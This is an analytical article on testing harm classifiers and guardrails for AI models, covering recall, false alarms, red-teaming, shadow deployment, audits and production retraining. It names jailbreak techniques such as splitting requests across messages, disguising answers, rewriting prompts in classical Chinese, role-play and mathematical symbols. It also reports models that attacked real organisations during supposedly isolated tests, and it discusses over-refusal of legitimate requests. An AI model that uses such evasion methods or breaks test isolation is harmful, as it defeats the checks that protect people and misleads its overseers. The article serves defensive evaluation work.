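Shared errors would have the opposite effect. A user who convinces Claude that an attack on a company's network is an authorised security test may also cause it to label the conversation harmless, because the same model responds to the user and assesses the conversation. The stronger classifier reads the same conversation and may make the same mistake. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harmful activity when users deliberately try to get around it. Experts could settle many of the disagreements by reading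 conversations that only one of the two systems flagged, but to find misuse that both missed, they would have to read conversations that neither flagged.

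## Which tests suit a classifier of harmful AI outputs before release?

A classifier that isn't in use yet has raised no flags for reviewers to check. But the developer can choose what to test it on, and someone who deliberately writes a request for help with a weapon already knows its label. However, measuring recall requires different test items from measuring false alarms.

### Recall and false alarms need different test material

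A developer needs roughly 140 harmful outputs to estimate a recall of around 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample would need 140,000 outputs to include that many. If only ten outputs in a million were harmful, which is plausible for serious help with weapons, it would need 14 million. Developers therefore write harmful prompts themselves or pay others to do it.

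Developers can't measure a classifier's false-positive rate with harmful prompts alone, and adding a few hundred harmless ones doesn't help much. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless outputs, or one in 2,000 on average, measuring that rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 190,000 harmless outputs. Ordinary traffic easily provides that many. As long as harm is much rarer than flags, the developer can count every flag as a false positive and still get nearly the right rate.

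Harmless prompts written for a test are also a poor substitute for ordinary traffic. Someone asked to write harmless chemistry questions will probably produce textbook ones, while real users paste in safety data sheets, plot crime novels and make dark jokes.

### The unit that the classifier scores

A flag can apply to a single output, an exchange (a prompt and the model's response), a whole conversation or an account. The error rate for one unit doesn't carry over to the others. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and these errors are independent. It will wrongly flag about 1% of harmless conversations that contain 20 exchanges, and 26% of users who have 30 such conversations in a month. In practice, false alarms cluster because some users, such as toxicology students, often ask questions that look alarming. Fewer users would then be wrongly flagged, but some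 would be flagged repeatedly.

Recall also depends on whether it is measured per exchange or per plan. Someone who needs five harmful answers to carry out a plan has to get past the classifier five times. If the classifier has a 60% chance of catching each harmful exchange, independently of the others, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one of the five. But if the person uses a trick that either works on all five or fails on all five, that chance stays at 60%.

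Some harm is visible only across several messages, because a user can split a dangerous request into parts that each look harmless. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic, in recommendations on safety evaluations published on 13 November 2026, argued that tests with single prompts may not show how models behave in practice. According to Ryan, the company's reason is that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

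A test of whole conversations should record when the classifier flagged a conversation, as well as whether it did. If the classifier is supposed to block harmful answers, flagging the sixth message is too late when the fifth message was the harmful answer.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. The classifiers focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a list of rules that describes permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses the rules to write harmful and harmless examples, and the developers train the classifiers on these examples.

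In the first of two sets of tests in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to try to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, and none got all ten answers in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the guarded model was a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions did.

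The researchers then trained improved classifiers to block information on chemical weapons and tested them automatically on jailbreaks held back from training. The guarded model refused over 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on Claude's live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The 3,000 hours of attacks tested the earlier classifiers, not these improved ones.

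### Thresholds and flag rates in the 2026 version

The 2025 system used separate classifiers for prompts and outputs. Attackers got around it by scattering a harmful request among harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer to look harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) therefore uses a classifier that scores the whole exchange. The final system adds a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it guards. The probe checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

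To compare the classifiers fairly during development, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a published log of a million ChatGPT conversations. On Claude's traffic, the systems with thresholds set this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries. The flag rate on the public log was therefore a reasonable but inexact estimate of the rate on live traffic.

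The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges during its month of shadow deployment, or 500 per million. The next table shows what results are possible at that flag rate for different prevalences of harmful content.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Possible precision | Possible recall | Possible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–2% | 0–100% | 0.049–0.050% |
| 100 | 0–20% | 0–100% | 0.040–0.050% |
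| 1,000 | 0–100% | 0–50% | 0–0.050% |

Suppose a classifier flags 500 of a million exchanges. If only ten of the million are harmful, at least 490 flags must be wrong, so precision is at most 2%. The false-positive rate must be about 0.05%, but recall could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If 1,000 are harmful, all the flags could be right, but they would catch at most half of the harmful exchanges.

Anthropic's research summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, whether or not the refusals were justified. To find the precision, people would have to read the flagged exchanges, which is manageable at 500 per million queries.

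Shadow deployment tests the classifier on current traffic from the product. But since the classifier doesn't act on its flags, the test can't show how people respond to being blocked. An attacker might rephrase the request until it gets through, and a chemistry teacher blocked by mistake might switch to a competitor.

### What red-teaming measures

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to break a system. The red-teamers for the 2026 paper looked for a single strategy that would make the guarded model answer eight forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of expected details, and the strategy worked on a question if the answer scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. The researchers classified a strategy that worked on more than five of the eight questions as a high-risk vulnerability.

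| System | Refused on live traffic | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) |
| Final system with a probe | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) |

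The intervals are calculated from the counts and assume that discoveries are independent. The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery in about 1,736 hours of attacks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The results therefore suggest an improvement over the older design but don't establish how large it is.

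Conditions also changed between the campaigns. For the last two systems, the organisers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and stopped deducting API credits for queries. Free queries encourage people to send more of them, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per query even if the classifier is no better. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system had almost the same number of vulnerabilities per query, but finding one took less time in the two-stage system, at 33 hours on average.

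These figures count the working strategies found per query sent, so they don't measure recall on real misuse. The participants sent about 114 queries an hour to the final system, and many of those queries were probably variations on the same idea. Real misusers will also behave differently from the participants. Many will simply ask for what they want, and the classifier probably catches nearly all of those requests. A few may have more skill and patience. Anyone who finds a working strategy can reuse it for other questions and share it, so one vulnerability might lead to no harmful outputs or to thousands.

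The result also depends on who searches for jailbreaks. Nobody in the bounty programme found a strategy that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

Red-teaming still has an important advantage over a labelled test set, because it tests the whole system against attackers who adapt to it. During their bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues received one report that looked like a universal jailbreak. The cause was a software fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) after the classifier had flagged the output. A test of the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault, because the classifier had correctly flagged the output.

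Developers can also replay recorded attacks against a new classifier, which comes closer to measuring recall. A test of the 2026 system used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks had never been used for training. Keeping these red-teamers out of the training data matters because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. With the best version of the probe, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This figure is probably too optimistic, because the recorded attackers weren't responding to the new classifier. An attack also counted as blocked if the classifier flagged the response at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared.

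### The nuclear-query classifier

In 2025, Anthropic presented a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Because the NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic couldn't share users' conversations, they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, and the NNSA confirmed the labels. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

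All the errors were misses, so the same prompts make up 3.8% of the full set and 5.2% of the harmful ones. About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts, so roughly 80 were harmless.

If a classifier makes no errors on 80 harmless prompts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.7%, with 95% confidence. On 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics, that would mean up to 3,700 false alarms. The recall estimate is more precise because it uses about 220 prompts, which gives an interval of roughly 91% to 97%. Both figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because Anthropic refined it over several rounds of testing and feedback. If the final test reused prompts from earlier rounds, the developers had already tuned the classifier to them.

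On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, which had brought nuclear weapons into the news. Anthropic's reviewers recognised these conversations as harmless with the help of a tool that summarises several flagged conversations together. The synthetic prompts didn't cover this kind of case because they were clear examples of harmful or harmless exchanges.

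Anthropic also describes an accidental blind test, in which the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of its red-teamers who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than results on prompts written to test the classifier, but Anthropic gives no counts, and red-teamers' prompts may still be more blatant than those of someone carefully misusing the model.

False positives and false negatives are easy to confuse when a report gives mainly an accuracy figure. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had mislabelled as harmful, but later corrected this.

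### Newly written prompts

A classifier can score well on a public test set because its developers trained it on the same or very similar prompts. To check for this, Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guardrails, which are classifiers that screen prompts for a language model. The test used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, many of which presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%.

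But accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones (10 out of 145). A guardrail that rarely flags anything will therefore be less accurate on the new set even if it detects harmful prompts equally well in both. The last column of the table shows how far accuracy would fall if each guardrail's recall and false-positive rate were the same on both sets.

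| Guardrail | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Fall | Fall due to the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57 points | 3 points |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26 points | 24 points |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 points | 5 points |

Qwen3Guard's decline is real, since its recall was about 90% on the public prompts and between 29% and 36% on the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B detected about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so most of its apparent decline comes from the different mix of prompts.

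Recall on new prompts at a fixed false-positive rate would be a more useful basis for comparing guardrails than how little their accuracy falls on those prompts. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best because its accuracy fell least. A small fall is a poor criterion by itself, because flipping a coin would give about 50% accuracy on both familiar and new prompts, with no fall. Granite-Guardian isn't much better than that, since it caught half of the harmful prompts and handled only 66% of the harmless ones correctly.

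The study also can't show why Qwen3Guard did so much worse on the new prompts. It may have memorised the public ones, but the new ones were also harder by design, as Young acknowledges. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by adding new prompts that are as blatant as the public ones. If recall is also lower on those, the classifier has probably learned the public set rather than the kind of harm.

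Young's results also support testing the exact configuration that will be deployed. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy on the same prompts ranged from 49% to 69% depending on the instructions that came with them. Two other guardrails sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

A low flag rate on ordinary traffic can hide frequent refusals for a small group of users. If 0.5% of exchanges come from people with legitimate but alarming questions, and the classifier flags 10% of those exchanges and nothing else, its overall flag rate is 0.05%. For a classifier of cyberattacks, that group would include defenders, who need to know how an attack works in order to stop it.

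Developers can test for false positives with harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. In a small example from the 2026 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, the probe and the larger classifiers had the same flag rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

The labels in such a set need careful thought. One of Young's examples of a disguised attack is the question "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" (social engineering is tricking people into giving away information or access). A company's security staff could easily ask the same thing. If the test set labels the question harmful, the test counts a guardrail's refusal to answer them as correct.

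Ryan reports that Anthropic's November recommendations call for measuring both how often models comply with harmful requests and how often they reject harmless ones. In biology and cybersecurity, the company wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that could enable harm. For conversations about suicide, it notes that a model could score perfectly on a refusal test by refusing everyone, including people who need support. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic likewise asks evaluators to count both harm and excessive refusal as failures.

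Testing a classifier on hard harmless prompts shows which legitimate requests it blocks, but not how many false alarms to expect in ordinary use. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested two text guardrails on harmful prompts, hard harmless prompts and more ordinary harmless prompts. Their figures imply that WildGuard blocked 78 of the 100 hard harmless prompts and 13 of the 100 more ordinary ones, while Llama Guard blocked 10 and 1, respectively. To estimate the overall false-positive rate, a developer would need to know how common each kind of prompt is in real traffic.

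### What a guardrail adds to the model's own refusals

When a model with a guardrail refuses a harmful request, either the guardrail blocked it or the model refused by itself. Published safety figures often count the two together. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful requests. The model alone would refuse 800 and answer 200. The guardrail flags 900, including 780 that the model would have refused anyway. The guardrail's recall on harmful requests is 90%, but it prevents only 120 of the 200 harmful answers, or 60%.

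To measure the guardrail's added value, the developer has to run the same requests with and without it:

added value = harmful answers without the guardrail − harmful answers with it

Zhang, Guan and colleagues measured a related figure, the guardrail's share of all refusals. They could count this exactly because the guardrail replaces the model's response with a fixed message. They tested WildGuard with two open models and 100 prompts in each condition.

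| What the guardrail could read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

Test datasets often store the original request next to the disguised one, so the case in the last row can easily occur in a test. It can't occur in use, because an attacker supplies only the disguised request. Compared with no guardrail, WildGuard reduced the success rate of attacks by 9 to 20 percentage points when it was given the disguised request, and appeared to reduce it by 38 to 59 points when it was given the original.

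The image test also shows that total refusals are a poor measure of a guardrail, because the model refuses some requests itself. With one model, the system refused 100 of 100 harmful requests when it had an image-reading guardrail and 91 when it had a text-only one. The image-reading guardrail had blocked 99 of the requests, and the text-only one had blocked none. With a model that answers such requests more readily, 60% of attacks succeeded without a guardrail, 2% with the image-reading guardrail, and about 60% with either of two text-only ones.

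The guardrail's share of refusals can overstate its added value. In the example with 1,000 requests, it would produce 900 of the 920 refusals (98%) but prevent only 60% of the harmful answers. A developer who can run only one of the two tests would learn more by switching the guardrail off.

### Comparison at a matched false-alarm rate

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared several harm monitors against the models' own refusals. They tested 15 open models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts whose wording made it less obvious which were harmful. The models typically refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. To compare the monitors at the same false-alarm rate, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

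| Method | Harmful prompts caught (median over 15 models) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 24% |
| Classifiers based on the meaning of sentences | 33–35% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separately trained guardrail | 40% |
| Latent Guard, reading the model's activations at the end of the prompt | 23% |
| Latent Guard, reading them just before the reply | 44% |

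Nearly all of these methods were close to perfect on prompts like those used in training. On the harder prompts, Latent Guard did no better than counting words when it read the end of the prompt. When it read just before the reply, it caught more than the model's refusals did, but its scores largely tracked whether the model would refuse. Such a monitor is least useful when a jailbreak has gotten the model to answer, which is also when it is needed most.

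Part of the 44% also comes from the researchers' method of identifying refusals by searching for set phrases. They audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Grading errors can therefore affect the standard of comparison as well as the monitor's score.

These results don't apply directly to the probe in Anthropic's system, which also reads the model's activations while the model writes its response. They still suggest comparing any such probe with simple text classifiers and with the refusals of the model it guards.

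A comparison at matched false-positive rates depends on which harmless prompts were used to set the threshold. When Mishra and colleagues set it on harmless requests that sounded alarming, one probe beat the model's refusals by a wide margin. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, while the model refused 4%. A developer should therefore report the false-positive rate separately for each kind of harmless prompt, including ordinary traffic.

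### Choosing a set of tests

A reasonable minimum before release is to test the classifier on a harmful set with newly written prompts, a large sample of ordinary traffic and a set of hard harmless prompts, all scored at the threshold that will be used. Red-teaming is also worthwhile where people have a strong reason to evade the classifier. In its November recommendations, Anthropic advises developers to define what they want to measure before testing and to document the configuration so that others can repeat the test.

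| Design | Question it answers | Material it needs | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of ordinary conversations | How often will the classifier flag ordinary use? | Hundreds of thousands of exchanges, mostly harmless | Misses, and differences between the log and the product's own traffic |
| Shadow deployment | How often does it flag current traffic, and how many flags are right? | Live traffic, and people to read the flagged exchanges | Misses, and how users react to being blocked |
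| Constructed harmful set | What share of known kinds of harm does it catch? | Hundreds of harmful items of many kinds | False alarms, and kinds of harm that nobody thought of |
| Newly written prompts | Does recall hold up on unfamiliar material? | New prompts, both blatant and disguised | The authors' own idea of what is difficult |
| Hard harmless set | Which legitimate requests does it block? | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, labelled by experts | How common such requests are |
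| Long conversations | Does it notice gradual escalation, and early enough? | Conversations of many messages, labelled as a whole | Harm spread over several conversations or accounts |
| Red-teaming | How much effort does it take to get past the whole system? | Skilled attackers, fixed goals, and records of time and queries | How much real misuse gets through, and attacks that nobody found |
| Guardrail switched on and off | How many harmful answers does the guardrail prevent? | The same requests, run with and without it | Whether the result holds for a different model |
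| Matched false-alarm rate | Which classifier catches more for the same number of false alarms? | Scores from every candidate on the same items | Kinds of harmless prompt missing from the set |

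## How can a deployed classifier be checked when its own actions hide the outcome?

Once a classifier is in use, its flags change what happens next. If it blocks an answer about making a toxin, nobody can use that answer, so no later event will confirm that the block prevented harm. If it lets such an answer through, somebody may get hurt, but investigators may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

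Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases involved work that could support biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The users were working scientists. Anthropic banned their accounts, so it can no longer see what they do next. The company said it couldn't assert that they intended harm, or show that anyone would have used the work to build a weapon. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* adds that a review of 30 days of activity found about 35 research efforts of possible concern, where intent was also uncertain.

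Reviewers can still compare a blocked item with the written policy if they have its text. When a classifier blocks a request before the model starts to answer, they have only the request. The developer can then run the model offline on the stored request, without showing the user the answer. This lets reviewers learn whether the model would have refused anyway and whether its answer would have broken the policy.

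### Retraining on flagged items

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs each month use familiar wording and 100 use coded language. Classifier A flags all of the familiar ones and none of the coded ones. Reviewers confirm that the 900 are harmful, and the developer trains the next version on them, using unflagged outputs as the harmless examples. The new version flags the same 900 but raises only 5,000 false alarms, so precision rises from 8.3% to 15.3%. The operator can see this improvement, but can't see that recall is still 90% or that the training data now includes coded outputs labelled as harmless.

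Some of the users whose requests the classifier blocks will switch to coded language. If 300 of the 1,000 harmful outputs use it a few months later, and the classifier misses those but catches the rest, recall falls to 70%. The operator sees 700 confirmed flags instead of 900 and may conclude that harm has declined. To avoid this mistake, the operator needs evidence other than the classifier's flags.

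### A standing random audit

The most direct source of evidence is a continuous audit. If reviewers read 2,000 random outputs a week, they will read 104,000 in a year and find about 104 harmful ones, including about 10 that A missed. At half a minute per output, the reading takes roughly 870 hours a year. The operator can use some of the audited items for retraining but has to choose at random which ones to hold out for testing.

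Privacy is the ethical limit on auditing, because most of the people whose conversations reviewers read will have done nothing wrong. A language model can screen the conversations first so that people read far fewer, but then the audit can only find what that model detects.

Anthropic monitors its internal traffic in this way. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists sampling rates from 100% for some common agent tools down to 0.02% for the least closely watched traffic. A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 records of agent activity a week. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened where the rate was 0.2%. If an attack takes 100 exchanges and each is sampled independently at that rate, the chance of sampling at least one is 18%. Sampling at such a low rate can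 be enough to estimate how common a behaviour is, but it's a poor way to catch a rare incident.

### Planting known harmful items

Airport security tests its screeners with a method called threat image projection. Software inserts stored images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records how often the screeners notice them. An operator can test a classifier in much the same way.

1. Experts write harmful requests and conversations, confirm the labels, and keep them out of the training data.
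2. Test accounts send them through the same route as ordinary traffic, at random times.
3. The operator records which ones the classifier flagged, and whether each flag reached the log and the reviewers.
4. Staff remove the planted items from the statistics on real misuse, and replace any that later enter the training data.

If the classifier flags 180 of 200 planted items, its recall on them is 90%, with a 95% interval of 85% to 93%. As with any constructed test set, this estimate applies only to the kinds of harm that the experts thought of.

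The main burden is keeping up a steady supply of fresh material. Planted items must also be safe. Only staff should be able to open the test accounts, and a planted post on a social network must stay hidden from other users. Reviewers who handle disturbing material shouldn't have to see a lot more of it for a test.

Evaluators cannot create test images of child sexual abuse, but they can use some real uploads instead. Hash-matching compares an upload with a database of known images, so it identifies harmful images independently of the classifier. The operator can run the classifier on those uploads and count how many it also flags. Anthropic lists 12,614 reports from hash matches between January and June 2026, and 2,018 from a classifier for images not yet in the databases. Recall on the known images may overestimate recall on new ones, especially if the developer trained the classifier on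 the same databases.

### Leaving some flags without action

For a mild category such as spam or rudeness, the platform can leave up a random 5% of flagged posts. With A's 10,890 flags, that is about 545 posts, of which about 45 are harmful. The platform can then compare the replies, user reports and authors' later behaviour with those for the posts it acted on. This measures whether the action does any good, which reading the posts can't establish. It doesn't reveal misses, because the platform already leaves unflagged posts up.

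The platform leaves the 45 harmful posts up only for measurement. That may be acceptable for rude replies if the platform limits how many people see them and takes a post down when someone complains.

Leaving flagged content unblocked as an experiment is unacceptable when the harm could be severe. Leaving 45 sets of weapon instructions unblocked would put people at risk who never agreed to take part, and the damage could be irreversible. The operator would also gain very little, because reviewers can judge whether a block was right by reading the blocked item.

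In a safer experiment, the operator lowers the threshold for a random 5% of traffic and has reviewers read the extra flags. The reviewers find some of the harmful items that score just below the usual threshold and would normally be missed. The experiment is safer because the classifier still blocks everything it would otherwise have blocked. However, users in that 5% will see more false alarms.

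### Comparing items on either side of the threshold

An operator can sometimes learn the effect of an action without changing anything. If a platform hides posts that score 0.80 or more, a post that scores 0.801 will be very similar to one that scores 0.799, but the platform hides only the first. A clear difference in what happens to such posts afterwards is probably due to the hiding. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

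Suppose there are 2,000 posts just below the threshold and 2,000 just above it. Within a week, 12% of the authors in the first group and 9% of those in the second break the rules again. Hiding a post seems to reduce repeat violations by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 5. Reviewers have to judge the later posts without using the classifier's flags, or its mistakes will affect the measured outcome.

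The result holds only near the threshold and may not apply to a post that scores 0.99. The comparison also fails if authors can test their wording and edit a post until it scores 0.799, because the two groups then contain different kinds of people. An unusual number of posts just below the threshold can suggest this kind of editing. Many misses are also far from the threshold, such as the 14 Bluesky images that scored high only in categories without a rule.

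### Appeals and reports

Appeals reveal some false alarms, and user reports reveal some misses. People choose whether to appeal or report, so the share of appeals that succeed can be very different from the share of flags that were wrong.

Classifier B flags 1,599 outputs, of which 999 (62.5%) are harmless. Suppose the system blocks them all, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Most people with a harmless request just rephrase it, so only 2% of them appeal, while 10% of those with a harmful request appeal, hoping to get the block overturned.

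| | Blocked | Appeals if harmful users complain more | Appeals if harmless users complain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 999 | 20 (2%) | 100 (10%) |
| Harmful | 600 | 60 (10%) | 12 (2%) |
| Share of appeals that succeed | | 25% | 89% |

An operator who mistook the success rate for the share of wrong blocks would report 25% in one case and 89% in the other, for the same classifier. Neither figure is close to 62.5%, or to B's false-positive rate of 0.1%.

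Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans between July and December 2025 and granted about 1,700 of them, or 3.3%. If those reversals were right, at least 1,700 bans were wrong. The 3.3% can't be applied to the people who didn't appeal. To estimate how many of them the company banned wrongly, staff would have to review a random sample of their cases.

User reports are even weaker evidence for chatbots than for social networks, where the target of a threat may see it and complain. In a private chat, the only reader is often the person who asked for the harmful answer.

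Outside sources can reveal misses that no user would report. Anthropic compares its own data with outside threat reports and watches social media and hacker forums. A competitor's disclosure can also prompt a search. In 2026, some of Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. A letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) notes that the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) takes this as a reason to doubt that the company's monitoring alone would detect serious misbehaviour.

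Each confirmed report adds to a minimum count of misses, but a month without reports proves little.

### When the flag rate moves

The flag rate depends on three quantities, by the same formula as the prevalence that a model judge reports:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

A change in any of them can move it. The table starts from classifier A's usual month and changes one thing at a time.

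| What changed | Flags per million | Correct flags | Recall on a fixed test set | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,890 | 900 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Harm doubles | 11,780 | 1,800 | 90% | 2,000 |
| Harmless users ask more alarming questions (false-positive rate 1.1%) | 11,889 | 900 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Harmful users adopt wording that A misses (recall 70%) | 10,690 | 700 | 90% | 1,000 |
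| Harm falls by 22% | 10,692 | 700 | 90% | 778 |
| A faulty update lowers recall to 70% | 10,690 | 700 | 70% | 1,000 |

Reading the flags distinguishes a rise in harm from a rise in false alarms, because the number of correct flags doubles when harm rises and stays the same when only false alarms rise. The last three rows look practically identical to someone who reads only flags. The operator can identify the faulty update by running a fixed test set through every version of the classifier. The operator can also run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a while, since any difference in their flags must then come from the classifier.

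Neither check can distinguish evasion from a real decline in harm, because old test items don't contain the new wording. A simple random audit could, but it would have to cover more than 250,000 outputs in each period to detect a 22% fall. Planting test items in the latest wording takes less work, but the operator has to know that wording.

A recall estimate can therefore go out of date when users adapt, when the developer changes the classifier, or when a new version of the guarded model writes different outputs. Between April 20 and September 11, 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties that covered three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. It also built an automated red-teaming system and gave it the same eight questions for each generation. The system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations of question and generation, and it needed 24 to 48 hours, while the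 bounties had taken weeks to months. Developers can use such a system to retest every new version. If attackers can build one too, old estimates will go out of date sooner.

Results from the random audit also go out of date, and the ten or so misses it finds in a year may come from several versions of the classifier. Each estimate should include the dates of the traffic and the versions of the classifier, the guarded model and the policy.

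### A guardrail updated from production failures

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has partly automated the cycle of finding failures and retraining. Staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, red-teaming exercises, research papers and security forums. They learn of new harmful topics mostly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling. Software also searches the traffic for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and passes groups of at least 30 similar ones to staff.

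Once staff confirm a failure, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples based on it, and the system trains a new version of the guardrail. The new version goes into use if its F1 on the new threat is at least 0.95 and its F1 on earlier threats has fallen by no more than 5 points. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system met this standard for 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text.

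Ming and colleagues describe six of the threats in detail. They built a test set for each from real traffic and a few harmless items added by staff, and left out the examples that had guided the training data.

| Threat, in order of the updates | F1 just before the update | F1 just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 0.25 | 0.99 |
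| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Role-play | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 0.69 | 0.97 |

The last column is good evidence that each update fixed the problem it targeted. The final version also scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on three sets of published attacks it was not trained on, so it learned more than patterns specific to Sangfor's customers.

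The middle column comes closer to measuring how the guardrail does on a threat it hasn't been trained for, which is what an operator wants to know. But a threat is included in the table only if the guardrail handled it badly, so these scores are probably lower than they would be for new threats in general.

The paper gives recall and false-positive rates for only two of the threats. On gambling, the original guardrail caught 43% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones. On role-play, it caught 97% of the harmful requests but wrongly flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

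These test sets can measure recall on known threats but not on all harmful traffic. Say 800 of 1,000 harmful requests are of familiar kinds, 100 are about gambling, and 100 are of a kind nobody has discovered. If the guardrail catches 95% of the first group, 99% of the second and none of the third, its overall recall is 86%. No test set built from known failures contains the third group. The 14 out of 15 figure has the same limit, since it counts only threats somebody noticed.

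The search for unfamiliar conversations helps because it doesn't rely on the guardrail's verdict. It can still miss harm that resembles the training data, and harm so rare that 30 similar conversations never accumulate. Labelling a random sample of allowed traffic with every update would at least give an upper limit on the amount of undiscovered harm.

### Anthropic's review of contractor conversations

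Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a gap in classifier coverage that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so Anthropic had no record of what the classifiers would have caught.

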